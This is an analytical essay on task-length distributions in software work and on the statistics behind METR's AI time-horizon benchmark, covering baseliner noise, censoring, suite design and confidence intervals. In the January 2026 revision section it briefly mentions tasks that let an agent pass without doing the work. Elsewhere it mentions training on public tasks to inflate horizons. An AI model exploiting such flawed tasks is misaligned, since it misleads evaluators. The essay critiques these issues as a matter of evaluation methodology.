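In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, the software developer Erik Bernhardsson compared estimated and actual task times in a public dataset. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1 and the mean was 1.81. The data were probably SiP's, since they had an odd spike at seven hours, the length of SiP's working day. Bernhardsson dropped tasks with estimates of seven hours or less and found that the logarithms of the remaining ratios did not quite follow a normal distribution. Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, fitted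 them well. Bernhardsson attributes this to some tasks being much more uncertain than others. If each task's overrun ratio is lognormal with its own σ, and σ varies between tasks in a particular way, the logarithms of the combined ratios follow a Student's t.

*Task estimation*, an essay about another company, describes a team that recorded its working time mostly to within five minutes and signed out of tasks during meetings. The ratio of actual to estimated time had the same distribution for tasks estimated at two, five and 13 hours, a lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ of 1. The average task took about 1.6 times its estimate, and the overrun persisted even when developers tried to allow for it.

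| Ratio of actual to estimated time | Bernhardsson's fit | Lognormal in *Task estimation* |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| 99th percentile | 32 | 10 |
| 99.99th percentile | 55 million | 41 |
| Mean | Infinite | 1.65 |

The infinite mean comes from the choice of curve, because any Student's t-distribution fitted to logarithms implies one, however mild the data. The ratio grows exponentially with its logarithm, and the distribution's tail falls too slowly to offset that growth. The average ratio in Bernhardsson's data is 1.81, close to the lognormal's 1.65. The 55 million figure is for one task in 10,000, and the entire SiP collection has about 10,000 tasks. An overrun that large would turn an eight-hour estimate into 50,000 years of continuous work. Bernhardsson calls the model "a big if" and would like to test it on a much larger data set.

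The evidence that some tasks are more uncertain than others is much stronger than the evidence for an infinite mean. Jones and Cullum's equations for the middle half of SiP times imply a σ of about 0.2 for tasks estimated at one hour and about 0.9 for tasks estimated at 35 hours. Pooling tasks with different σ gives a heavier tail than a single lognormal. But the mean can be infinite only if σ has no upper limit, as in the distribution Bernhardsson used for σ.

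A mixture of two lognormals can have a much heavier tail than a single lognormal with the same σ. Suppose 80% of tasks are routine, with a σ of 0.5, and 20% are exploratory, with a σ of 2, and both groups have a median ratio of 1. The overall σ is 1, the same as in *Task estimation*. In the mixture, 2.5% of tasks take more than ten times their estimate and 0.2% take more than 100 times, compared with 1.1% and 0.0002% for the single lognormal. Between those two points, the mixture's tail falls about as fast as a power law with an index of 1.07, which is close to the index of 1 at which a power law's mean becomes infinite. The mixture's mean is 2.4.

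An analyst could therefore find a lognormal in one company and something like a power law in another because the second pools a wider range of work. Record keeping may add to the difference, since one SiP developer left routine tasks open and kept adding hours to them. A team whose members sign out for meetings will have fewer such entries.

*Task estimation* is good evidence about the middle of the distribution but poor evidence about its tail. The data are confidential, the published plots are illustrations, and the essay reports no comparison with other heavy-tailed curves. Its proposed mechanism, that developers retry a task a random number of times and this creates a lognormal, is also doubtful. Retries add to a task's time rather than multiplying it, so if each attempt takes a similar time and has the same chance of success, the total has only an exponential tail. A reader made a similar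 objection and suggested nested loops, such as repeated attempts at a solution within repeated rounds of review, which would multiply.

### Cost overruns on IT projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues make the strongest claim for a power law, though their claim concerns the cost of whole projects. They collected 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US federal agencies and half through companies that agreed to share their records. They could calculate an overrun ratio for 4,677 of these, with a median of 1.0, a mean of 1.8 and a maximum of 280. The maximum came from a workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

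They followed Clauset's procedure and found a power law with a tail index of 1.3 above a ratio of 2, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. The power law passed two versions of the check of fit, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.27. It also agrees with the worst case, a ratio of 280, since it implies that the largest ratio in a sample of this size would typically be around 240. The lognormal they fitted to all ratios above 1 is clearly wrong, because it has a σ of 0.72 and gives a project over budget only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 280.

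The case against a wider lognormal is weaker. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the two distributions directly, and the result strongly favoured the power law, but they used every project with a ratio above 1. Their own procedure had found that the power law begins at 2, and they report no comparison from there. They did reject a lognormal fitted only to ratios above 10, but their power law implies that only about 60 projects would have ratios that high. When they repeated the lognormal fit on resampled data, its σ averaged 3.4 and varied widely. A lognormal that wide is nearly straight on a logarithmic plot, so few data sets could be used to distinguish it from a power law.

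The tail is also smaller than the headline sample suggests. According to an *Author's clarification* (2023) from the same team, 1,870 projects had a ratio above 1 and only 495 had a ratio above 2. Clauset and colleagues needed twice that many to locate a threshold, and in the resampled data the threshold did vary, with a standard deviation of 1.2 around an average of about 2.

The estimated index also falls as the threshold rises. It is 2.2 above a ratio of 1, 1.3 above a ratio of 2, and less than 1 for thresholds between about 7 and 19. The index would stay constant under a single power law and rise under a single lognormal. A mixture of ordinary projects and a small, much riskier group could produce this pattern. Flyvbjerg and colleagues looked for such groups by dividing the projects by size, type, duration and source, but found no significant differences between the tails, so any riskier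 group must differ in some other way. They also conclude that the average IT cost overrun does not exist, because the mean is infinite if the index is below 1. But their fitted curve puts only about 95 projects above a ratio of 7, and the index of 1.3 they fitted to the whole tail implies a finite mean.

Cost is also an imperfect measure of labour, since an IT budget can include licences and equipment. The team had effort estimates for only 158 projects. These had a tail index of 1.6 above a ratio of 1.49, and a power law passed the goodness-of-fit test, as it nearly always does with so little data. Little's 2006 study, which they cite, compared the actual and estimated durations of 106 projects at one company and found a lognormal distribution, but that sample is too small to rule out a power law. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' simulated cascades had a p-value of 0.07, so by Clauset's 10% rule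 they don't follow a power law either.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the heaviest tail. Percival, who summarised the study in a newsletter, gives the tail index for IT as 0.92. The change from 1.3 to 0.92 turns a finite mean into an infinite one and is several times the standard error of 0.06 in the 2022 paper. That standard error is calculated as if the threshold and the shape of the tail were known, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty.

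### How real tails end

No software task can take longer than people are able to work on it. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, and most employers would stop paying for a task long before that. Task lengths therefore have an upper limit and a finite mean, but under a power law the mean may depend mostly on that limit. If task lengths follow a power law with an index of 0.92 from one hour upwards and nothing exceeds 200 hours, the mean is 6.1 hours. The mean rises to 9.6 hours if the limit is 2,000 hours, and to 13.9 hours if it is 20,000. A company that has never had a task near the limit can't work out the mean from its own records.

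An upper limit also makes a power law look like a lognormal. With the limit at 200 hours, the local tail index of the same power law rises from 0.98 at ten hours to 1.95 at 100. A lognormal steepens towards the right in much the same way, so a curve with that shape may be a power law close to its limit.

Treating cancelled tasks as finished also makes a tail look lighter than it is. In the example with five tasks above eight hours, suppose the developer gave up on the longest after 60 hours. The standard correction for censoring keeps all five times in the sum but counts only the four finished tasks in the numerator, which lowers the estimate from 1.20 to 4/4.18, or 0.96. That one cancelled task changes the implied mean from finite to infinite. The correction also assumes that people give up for reasons unrelated to how much work remains. They probably give up more often on tasks that are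 going badly, so the true tail may be heavier still. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects and expect that including them would have made the overruns worse.

Splitting large jobs into smaller tasks, as SiP and the CESAW teams did, removes much of the tail before anyone can measure it. The long tasks that remain are mostly ones that looked short at the start, so they reflect estimation errors as much as job length. The rule for choosing the next task from a queue can also remove a heavy tail from waiting times. In Jones's simulations, waiting times had a power-law tail when developers usually took the highest-priority task, but an exponential tail when a task's priority rose as it waited.

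### Which shape fits which distribution

A lognormal is the better working assumption for the lengths of tasks as teams record them, at least up to about a hundred hours. The stopwatch times in the largest CESAW project fitted a distribution with an even lighter tail. A power law is plausible for whole jobs, before anyone splits them into tasks, because some problems uncover further problems. Existing records can't rule one out, because splitting removes the cases that would reveal it. Anyone estimating how much work lies in jobs of several hundred hours should try both distributions and report how much the estimates differ.

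We have too little evidence to determine the shape of the tail when different people's times on the same task are compared. METR has about three successful times for each task that people completed, which is too few to fit a tail. Pooling times from many tasks would not solve this, because people's times vary more on some tasks than on others, so the pooled times would look heavier-tailed than those for individual tasks. Some of the longest times are also missing because people gave up before finishing. Experience, familiarity with the code and good tools plausibly multiply one another's effects, which favours a lognormal. Jørgensen's measurements of productivity offer a more direct check.

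Overrun ratios are the best evidence of a tail heavier than a single lognormal's. For individual tasks, a mixture of lognormals explains both Bernhardsson's data and the neater pattern in *Task estimation*, and it has a finite mean. For whole IT projects, a power law with an index of about 1.3 reasonably describes costs above twice the budget. A manager who has seen only a few dozen projects should therefore assume that the worst possible overrun is much larger than any they have seen. The infinite means have much weaker support, since Bernhardsson's depends on ratios in the millions, which nobody has observed, and the 2022 cost study's depends on fewer than about a hundred projects.

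## Giving one task a single length

A success curve needs one length for each task, but people take different amounts of time on the same task. METR has to reduce a few very different human times to one number, and for many tasks it has no successful human time. The resulting errors make horizons uncertain and matter most for the strongest agents.

### How much people differ on the same task

The best evidence on this spread comes from *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* (Jørgensen, 2023), which brings together four datasets in which programmers separately did the same tasks, 21 in all. In the largest, 494 developers taking a course wrote the same ten programs in C, which took three to seven hours each on average. In another, 20 Norwegian professionals each made the same five changes to a web system, which took four to 12 hours each.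 In the third, a hundred developers at two Eastern European companies did five Java tasks of eight to 40 minutes. In the fourth, 16 developers each built the same small web application, which took them 41 hours on average.

Jørgensen measured productivity as one divided by the effort a task took. On average, a developer at the 90th percentile was four times as productive as one at the 10th, and the more productive half was 2.44 times as productive as the other half. Productivity was skewed to the right on every task, with an average skewness of 1.79 (a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero). Because productivity is the inverse of time, the long right tail represents unusually fast developers. A heavy tail in task times would mean that a few developers were extremely slow, which the skewness in productivity doesn't show.

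Jørgensen compared six distributions on each task. The lognormal fit best for ten tasks, and a power law with an exponential cut-off fit best for another ten. A pure power law fit best only for a task that 15 of 100 developers had completed. The lognormal's advantage was larger than this count suggests, because for six of the ten tasks assigned to the power law with a cut-off, the statistical test could not separate the leading candidates and Jørgensen's tie-breaking rule chose the less flexible curve. In the set with 494 developers, the only one large enough for a sharp comparison, the lognormal fit best outright for nine of ten tasks. The reciprocal of a lognormal variable is also lognormal with the same σ, so that result for productivity also applies to time.

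Differences in skill don't explain all of the spread. Jørgensen reports in the abstract that about 30% of the variance lies within the same developer, and the two sets that allowed the calculation gave 36% and 37%. Each person did each task only once, so this share includes both how well a task happened to suit someone and luck on the day. Even if METR hired one standard programmer to do every task, the times would still be noisy. More experienced baseliners might not reduce the spread much either, since Jørgensen found that the differences between developers stayed about the same as experience increased.

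Jørgensen's variances imply a σ of about 0.45 for the Norwegian professionals and 0.59 for the developers on the course. METR's baseliners vary more, with a σ of 0.78 between successful attempts at the same task. The wider range of specialities in METR's tasks may explain the difference, because two people of equal general ability can differ greatly in how much they know about graphics processors or cryptography.

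### The choice of average

METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite, up from 12% in the original, because it had no usable human time or too few successes.

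Suppose three baseliners complete a task in two, three and nine hours. These times have a σ of 0.78, the same as METR's baselines. Their geometric mean is 3.8 hours and their arithmetic mean is 4.7 hours. If the slowest person had taken 18 hours instead of nine, the geometric mean would have risen by 26% and the arithmetic mean by 64%. With so few times per task, the arithmetic mean is a poor measure of difficulty because one slow person can change it so much.

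The geometric mean also suits METR's model, which bases its success curve on the logarithm of task length. If times are lognormal, their geometric mean estimates the median, the time that half of skilled people would beat, and it is as likely to overestimate a task's length by a given ratio as to underestimate it by that ratio.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to very short times, though. If the fastest baseliner had finished in ten minutes instead of two hours, perhaps by guessing the answer or knowing a shortcut, the geometric mean would have fallen by more than half, to 1.7 hours, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 4.1 hours. The median would have stayed at three hours in all of these cases. But the median of three lognormal times is a less precise estimate, with a standard error about 16% larger than that of their geometric mean.

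The bigger objection is that the geometric mean understates the labour a task requires. For METR's baseliners, the lognormal ratio of mean to median is

exp(0.78² / 2) = exp(0.304) = 1.36

An employer who assigned a hundred tasks with a median of 3.8 hours to randomly chosen baseliners would need about 510 hours of work, not 380. The geometric mean is therefore the wrong figure for comparing an agent's cost with a wage bill or adding up how much human work an agent could replace.

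Nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors at METR estimated in a note that using arithmetic means would make task lengths about 25% higher. This is less than the formula's 36% because METR has so few completion times per task. With a σ of 0.78, the expected arithmetic mean of three lognormal times is about 22% above the expected geometric mean, and with four times it is 26% above. The two means are identical for tasks where only one person succeeded.

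A constant 25% difference between the mean and the median would only rescale the task lengths. It would matter more if people's times varied more on long tasks than on short ones, because the gap would then widen with length. Jørgensen found signs of this. The 16 developers on the 41-hour project had one of the widest spreads in productivity, although clients had rated them highly and they had all passed a trial task. But this was a single project with few developers, and METR found no clear change in spread across its own baselined tasks. On that evidence, a single conversion factor is a fair approximation for the tasks people have completed, but it is more doubtful for the longest tasks, for which METR has almost no times.

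### Noise in the listed lengths

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much errors in task lengths might affect its time horizons. It treated each successful completion time as the task's true length multiplied by a random lognormal factor, and used tasks with several successes to estimate the spread of that factor. That gave the σ of 0.78, which puts 80% of individual baselines within about a factor of three of the true length. To judge its estimates, METR used tasks whose expected length a researcher had written down before anyone succeeded. The σ for these was 1.05, so 80% of estimates were within about a factor of four.

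Averaging reduces the error in baselined tasks. The geometric mean of *n* successful times has a σ of 0.78/√*n*, or 0.45 for three, and falls within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. A researcher's estimate has about twice the variance of a single baseline. The variance may be even higher for the tasks that depend on an estimate, because METR could only check estimates for tasks that somebody later completed, and those that nobody completed are probably harder to judge.

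Errors like these are as likely to overstate a task's length as to understate it, but most of the longest estimates will be too long. A suite contains many more four-hour tasks than 64-hour ones, so a task listed at 16 hours is more likely to be a four-hour task that METR rated four times too long than a 64-hour task that it rated four times too short.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly tasks become scarcer with length. Suppose the true lengths in a suite are lognormal, with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.5, and the errors are lognormal too. The best guess for the logarithm of a task's true length is then a fraction *w* of the logarithm of its listed length in hours, where

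w = 1.5² / (1.5² + σ²)

and σ is the log standard deviation of the error. For a task listed at 16 hours, the best guess is 16^w hours.

| Source of the listed length | σ of the error | Best guess for a task listed at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three successful baselines | 0.45 | 12.7 hours |
| One successful baseline | 0.78 | 8.9 hours |
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 6.4 hours |

If true lengths instead followed a power law, the listed length would be too high by the same factor, exp(ασ²), for tasks of any length. With a tail index α of 0.92 and a length estimated by a researcher, that factor is 2.8. Under the lognormal, the factor grows with length, from 2.5 for a task listed at 16 hours to 3.9 for one listed at 64 hours. A very long listed time is therefore more suspect if the true tail is light. METR chooses its tasks, so neither distribution need describe its suite exactly, but the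 suite has fewer tasks at the long end, where most of the lengths are estimates.

These errors bias horizons in different directions. If an agent completes a six-hour task that METR has listed at 16 hours, it gets credit for a 16-hour task, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. The 80% horizon is more sensitive to long tasks that are listed as short ones. An agent that fails a four-hour task listed at half an hour appears unreliable on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is too low.

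As a simple check, METR recalculated the horizons after reducing every task length above eight hours to eight. It had good reason to think that several tasks do take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, while older models and 80% horizons changed less. Some 50% horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated lengths can't be the main reason they are so long. However, the cap corrects only part of the error, because it doesn't change the length of a two-hour task listed at six hours.

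METR's other method was SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the lengths, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, with a variance equal to λ times the variance of the noise it thought was already there. It left out the very short tasks, which hardly affect the horizons at issue. For each value of λ it created 200 noisy versions of the data, calculated the horizons again, and fitted the curve

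horizon with added noise = observed horizon × exp(βλ)

Setting λ to −1 in this equation cancels the existing noise, which gives a corrected horizon of the observed horizon × exp(−β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to an hour and a quarter. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, the correction reduced the 50% horizon by 26%, from 7 hours 11 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, presumably because those horizons were well within the suite's range of task lengths, where tasks rated too long and tasks rated too short roughly balance. The size of the correction also depends on the success curve. With a logistic curve whose slope was the same for every agent, it lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6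 by only 6%, but that curve had given a shorter horizon before the correction.

SIMEX extrapolates from noisier data to less noisy data, where its estimates can't be checked. In METR's simulations for Opus 4.6, adding about as much noise as the data already contained had effects ranging from no change to an increase of 150%. METR judged that noise inflates the 50% horizons of the best models, and that the right correction is a reduction of perhaps 30%, but could be anything from zero to 60%. SIMEX also treats errors as independent, so it will not detect the bias if researchers tend to overestimate all long tasks, or all tasks in an unfamiliar field.

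### Attempts that failed

Baseliners failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks in the original suite, and Kwa and colleagues left out the failed attempts when they calculated task lengths. According to METR's note on limitations, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Even so, leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter, because slow workers are more likely to run out of time or patience than fast ones.

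Suppose a task has a median time of four hours and a σ of 0.78, and everyone who hasn't finished after four hours stops. Half the people finish, which is roughly the success rate in METR's data. The geometric mean of their times is only 2.1 hours, so the task appears to be about half its true length. Their times also have a σ of only 0.47, which makes people look more alike than they are. Jørgensen's data show a similar pattern on a Java task that only 15 of 100 developers completed, where the 90th percentile of productivity was 1.26 times the 10th, compared with about 2.7 times on the other four tasks in the set. METR's figure of 0.78 comes only from successful attempts, so the spread among all the people it hired is probably wider.

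The standard correction for censoring can make use of the failed attempts. A successful attempt contributes the probability density of its time, as in ordinary maximum likelihood. A failed attempt contributes the probability of taking longer than the time at which the person stopped:

L = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ S(cⱼ)

Here *f* is the density of completion times, *S* is the share of people who would take longer than a given time, the *tᵢ* are the successful times, and the *cⱼ* are the times at which people gave up. The estimated length is the median that maximizes L.

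In the earlier example, three people finished in two, three and nine hours. Suppose a fourth person gave up after six. With σ fixed at 0.78, the median estimated from the censored likelihood is 4.9 hours, 29% above the 3.8 hours that METR's method would give. Counting the failed attempt as a six-hour success would give 4.2 hours, which is still too low because the person had not finished. If the fourth person had instead stopped after 20 minutes, perhaps because of a broken internet connection, the estimate would hardly change, since almost everyone needs longer than that.

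This partly answers METR's reason for leaving failures out, since someone who quits to take another job causes no difficulty. But the estimate will still be too short if people quit because the task is going badly, as with the tasks that developers abandon at work. Other failures don't fit the method well. A baseliner who misreads the instructions and submits a wrong answer after three hours might have needed only another ten minutes. Some people would never have finished, so they have no completion time to estimate. METR would need to know why each attempt ended before it could treat them all properly, and it did not attempt this in its March analysis.

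Human failures can also serve as a standard for comparison. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to the baseliners as well as to each AI model. It defines the model's horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross, up to which the model is more reliable than the people. These horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison has some appeal, since nobody expects a person to complete every eight-hour task either. However, every attempt abandoned for an irrelevant reason lowers the human curve and moves the crossing point to longer tasks. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model can also move the crossing point a long way, which may account for much of the rapid growth.

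### Putting the uncertainty back in

METR's published confidence intervals account for the limited number of tasks and agent attempts, but they treat each task's length as exact. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in human times in the horizon estimates, covering both the small number of successes and the tasks that had only an estimated time. This widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The change is modest because the intervals were already wide and independent errors in many task lengths partly average out.

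Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas correcting for noise lowers them. For Opus 4.6, METR's simulations suggest a reduction of 25–40%. Multiplying the two corrections together changes its horizon from 12 hours to between nine and 13 hours. This range is only a rough guide, because the two analyses used different methods and the corrections may overlap. But it suggests that the published figure might be about right because the two errors roughly cancel. Applying only one correction could easily make the figure less accurate.

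An error shared by all tasks would be more serious for the level of the horizons, though not for doubling times. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for such an error, which corresponds to a benchmark whose baseliners were all slow, or all fast, by about one standard deviation, because the natural logarithm of 2.3 is 0.83, close to METR's own σ of 0.78. Adding tasks would not reduce this error if the same kind of people did them. METR says in its note on limitations that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, so horizons measured against them would be shorter.

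Giving harder tasks to stronger baseliners would also distort the trend. Suppose an ordinary baseliner would take one hour on an easy task and 16 hours on a hard one. If METR gives the hard task to someone twice as fast, it will list that task at eight hours. An agent's horizon that rises from the easy task to the hard one will then appear to have doubled three times, when by the standard of an ordinary baseliner it has doubled four times. The measured doubling time would be a third too long, and progress would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this but has asked METR for the data needed to check.

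Something similar could happen even if METR assigned people to tasks at random. A task's listed length reflects only the people who succeed, which is nearly everyone on an easy task but may be only the strongest on a hard one. Including failed attempts would partly correct this, but least reliably for tasks that very few people completed.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source projects, shows how much an error that varies with task length might matter. Its task lengths are estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors do some of the tasks and found that the estimates were too low by a larger factor for the easiest tasks than for the others. This makes weaker models' horizons too short, so the growth from weak to strong models looks too fast. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified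 was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates may explain part of this gap, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

METR's full trend has some protection against such errors because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, according to the note on limitations, which is about 13 doublings. If lengths gradually drifted by a factor of two over that range, the doubling time would change by only about 7%. The same drift between one hour and eight would affect the recent trend much more. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

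## Which task lengths a benchmark contains

Even if METR knew the exact length of every task, its time horizons would still depend on which tasks it put in the suite. Most real tasks are short, so a random sample of real work contains few of the long tasks at which the strongest agents begin to fail. A benchmark designer can instead choose tasks to cover every range of lengths, but then the suite won't resemble anyone's actual work.

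### Proportional and log-even samples

A proportional sample has the same mix of task lengths as real work. A log-even sample has the same number of tasks for every doubling of length, so it has as many between 16 and 32 hours as between one and two. The table compares the two samples for a suite of 200 tasks, with rounded numbers. Task lengths in real work here follow the lognormal used earlier, with a median of one hour and a σ of 1.48. The log-even sample runs from one minute to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

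| Task length | Proportional sample | Log-even sample |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 100 | 89 |
| 1 to 8 hours | 84 | 45 |
| 8 to 40 hours | 15 | 35 |
| Over 40 hours | 1 | 30 |

The proportional sample has 16 tasks above eight hours, and the log-even sample has 65. A heavier tail in real work would change the first count very little. Under the earlier power law with an index of 0.92, a proportional sample would have 15 tasks above eight hours, including three above 40 hours.

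A proportional sample suits a company that wants to know what share of its tasks an agent can complete, because the average success rate on the sample estimates that share directly. But it measures a long time horizon inefficiently. Under the logistic success curve, an attempt at a task with success probability *p* adds information about the horizon in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86 completes about 99% of six-minute tasks, so attempting one adds only a twentieth as much information as attempting a 16-hour task. Nobody knows the next agent's horizon in advance, but a log-even sample will have some tasks near that horizon if it falls within the sample's range.

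Measuring very high reliability would require yet another suite, with many more very short tasks. With the same slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a 99% horizon of only 34 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because such short tasks are hard to design and time, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Weights can convert results from one kind of sample to the other. To estimate success on real work from a log-even sample, one weights each task by its length band's share of real work divided by that band's share of the suite. In the example, a task of one to eight hours then counts 1.85 times and a task of over 40 hours counts 0.04 times. An agent that completes 90% of tasks in the shortest band, then 60%, 30% and 10% in the longer ones, would average 61% on the log-even sample and about 72% after reweighting.

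Reweighting reduces precision. The 200 log-even tasks, reweighted to match real work, are about as informative as 146 equally weighted ones. Reweighting the proportional sample to be log-even would leave the equivalent of only 44, because the one task above 40 hours would have to count as 30. Oversampling long tasks and weighting them down therefore preserves much more precision than undersampling them and weighting them up. Reweighting can't correct for task lengths that are missing from the suite.

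Weighting by length also can't correct for differences in the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The mix of lengths can't explain this gap, because a horizon already refers to tasks of a given length. The gap must come from other differences, such as how messy the work is and how strictly people judge it, and from errors in converting general benchmark scores into horizons. Results on METR's own tasks give some support to the first explanation. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that take people a minute or longer.

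### How METR built its suite

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours. They are grouped into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. In one family, the agent looks up simple facts on Wikipedia. METR aimed for a wide range of lengths and did not draw the tasks from any record of real work. The lengths are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. A perfectly even spread on that scale, over the same range, would have 67 tasks of up to 30 seconds and 26 of eight hours or more. METR's suite has 66 and 31.

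That range covers nearly 17 doublings of length. In a log-even suite, each doubling of an agent's horizon therefore adds only about six percentage points to its average success rate, or 14 tasks out of 228. A reader discussing *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay from December 2025, noticed this in METR's actual scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5, but its average score was 75% against GPT-5's 70%. The doubling is still meaningful, since it refers to tasks that take people twice as long, but gaining or losing only a few tasks changes an agent's horizon a lot.

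Agents tend to do similarly well on all the tasks in a family, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of a quarter, so the family counts four times as much as a family with a single task. Nguyen and Fithian explain that weighting all tasks equally would describe a task drawn at random from the suite, while weighting all families equally would describe a randomly drawn family. METR's square root is a compromise that describes neither. METR found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%. None of these weights reflects how often people do such tasks at work.

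### What the confidence intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the existing suite to imitate building a new one. It draws about 80 families at random from the 80 in the suite, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Within each family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws from the agent's attempts. It then recalculates the weights, fits the success curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Resampling tasks without regard to family would treat 20 near-copies of one task as 20 independent pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow.

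Near the top of the range, the interval depends on the few tasks that an agent still fails. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving five it never completed. If each of these five were a separate family, about one resample in eight would include two or fewer of the failures. The fitted curve would then fall so slowly that it might reach 50% only beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks to constrain it. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. Its upper end, 66 hours, is 5.5 times the estimate of 12 hours, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end.

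On most benchmarks, the best models' scores bunch together near the maximum once the tasks become too easy. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that on METR's benchmark, the confidence intervals widen instead. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours at the time, but METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed that to something like eight or 20 hours.

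The five RE-Bench tasks still in the suite had almost as large an effect. Leaving out all the public tasks, including these five, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its attempts at four of the RE-Bench tasks, while its predecessor succeeded in 0–50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

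METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. The bootstrap captures only part of this uncertainty, because resampling can repeat or omit existing tasks but can't add kinds of work that METR never included.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

*How to game the METR plot* argued that people were reading too much into a handful of tasks. During 2025, the horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to more than four, but only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The curve fitted to these results gave it a horizon of 59 minutes, even though it completed more than half of the one-to-two-hour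 tasks. The essay also pointed out that the task descriptions were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to, by training on similar cybersecurity and machine learning problems.

Only 14 tasks fall between one and four hours, mainly because METR spread 170 tasks over such a wide range. Even if the tasks had been spaced evenly on a log scale, only 20 would have fallen between those lengths. The fitted horizon also depends on shorter and longer tasks. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, a half-hour or eight-hour task adds about 70% as much information as a two-hour one. This holds only if the logistic curve has roughly the right shape. One reader instead estimated success at each length from nearby tasks alone, without the curve, and found somewhat wider intervals and a similar overall trend.

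A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth in horizons. The employee attributed this growth to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and to raw scores rising at a steady rate. A co-author of METR's original paper disagreed with parts of the essay but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the main reasons people overrate or misinterpret time horizons. The criticism is strongest for comparisons between models released a few months apart, where one or two tasks can decide which model ranks higher. It is weaker for the trend since 2019, which uses tasks of every length.

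### The January 2026 revision

METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing the description, the human time or both for 53 others. The new tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original study. METR generally removed or changed tasks because they were confusing, had scoring errors or let an agent pass without doing the work.

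| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on the revised suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The revision lowered the measured horizons of the oldest retested models and raised those of the newest, so the suite did not become easier or harder for all agents alike. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite and 61 times on the revised one, which adds 1.3 doublings to the measured progress over the 29 months between their releases. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead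 of retesting them.

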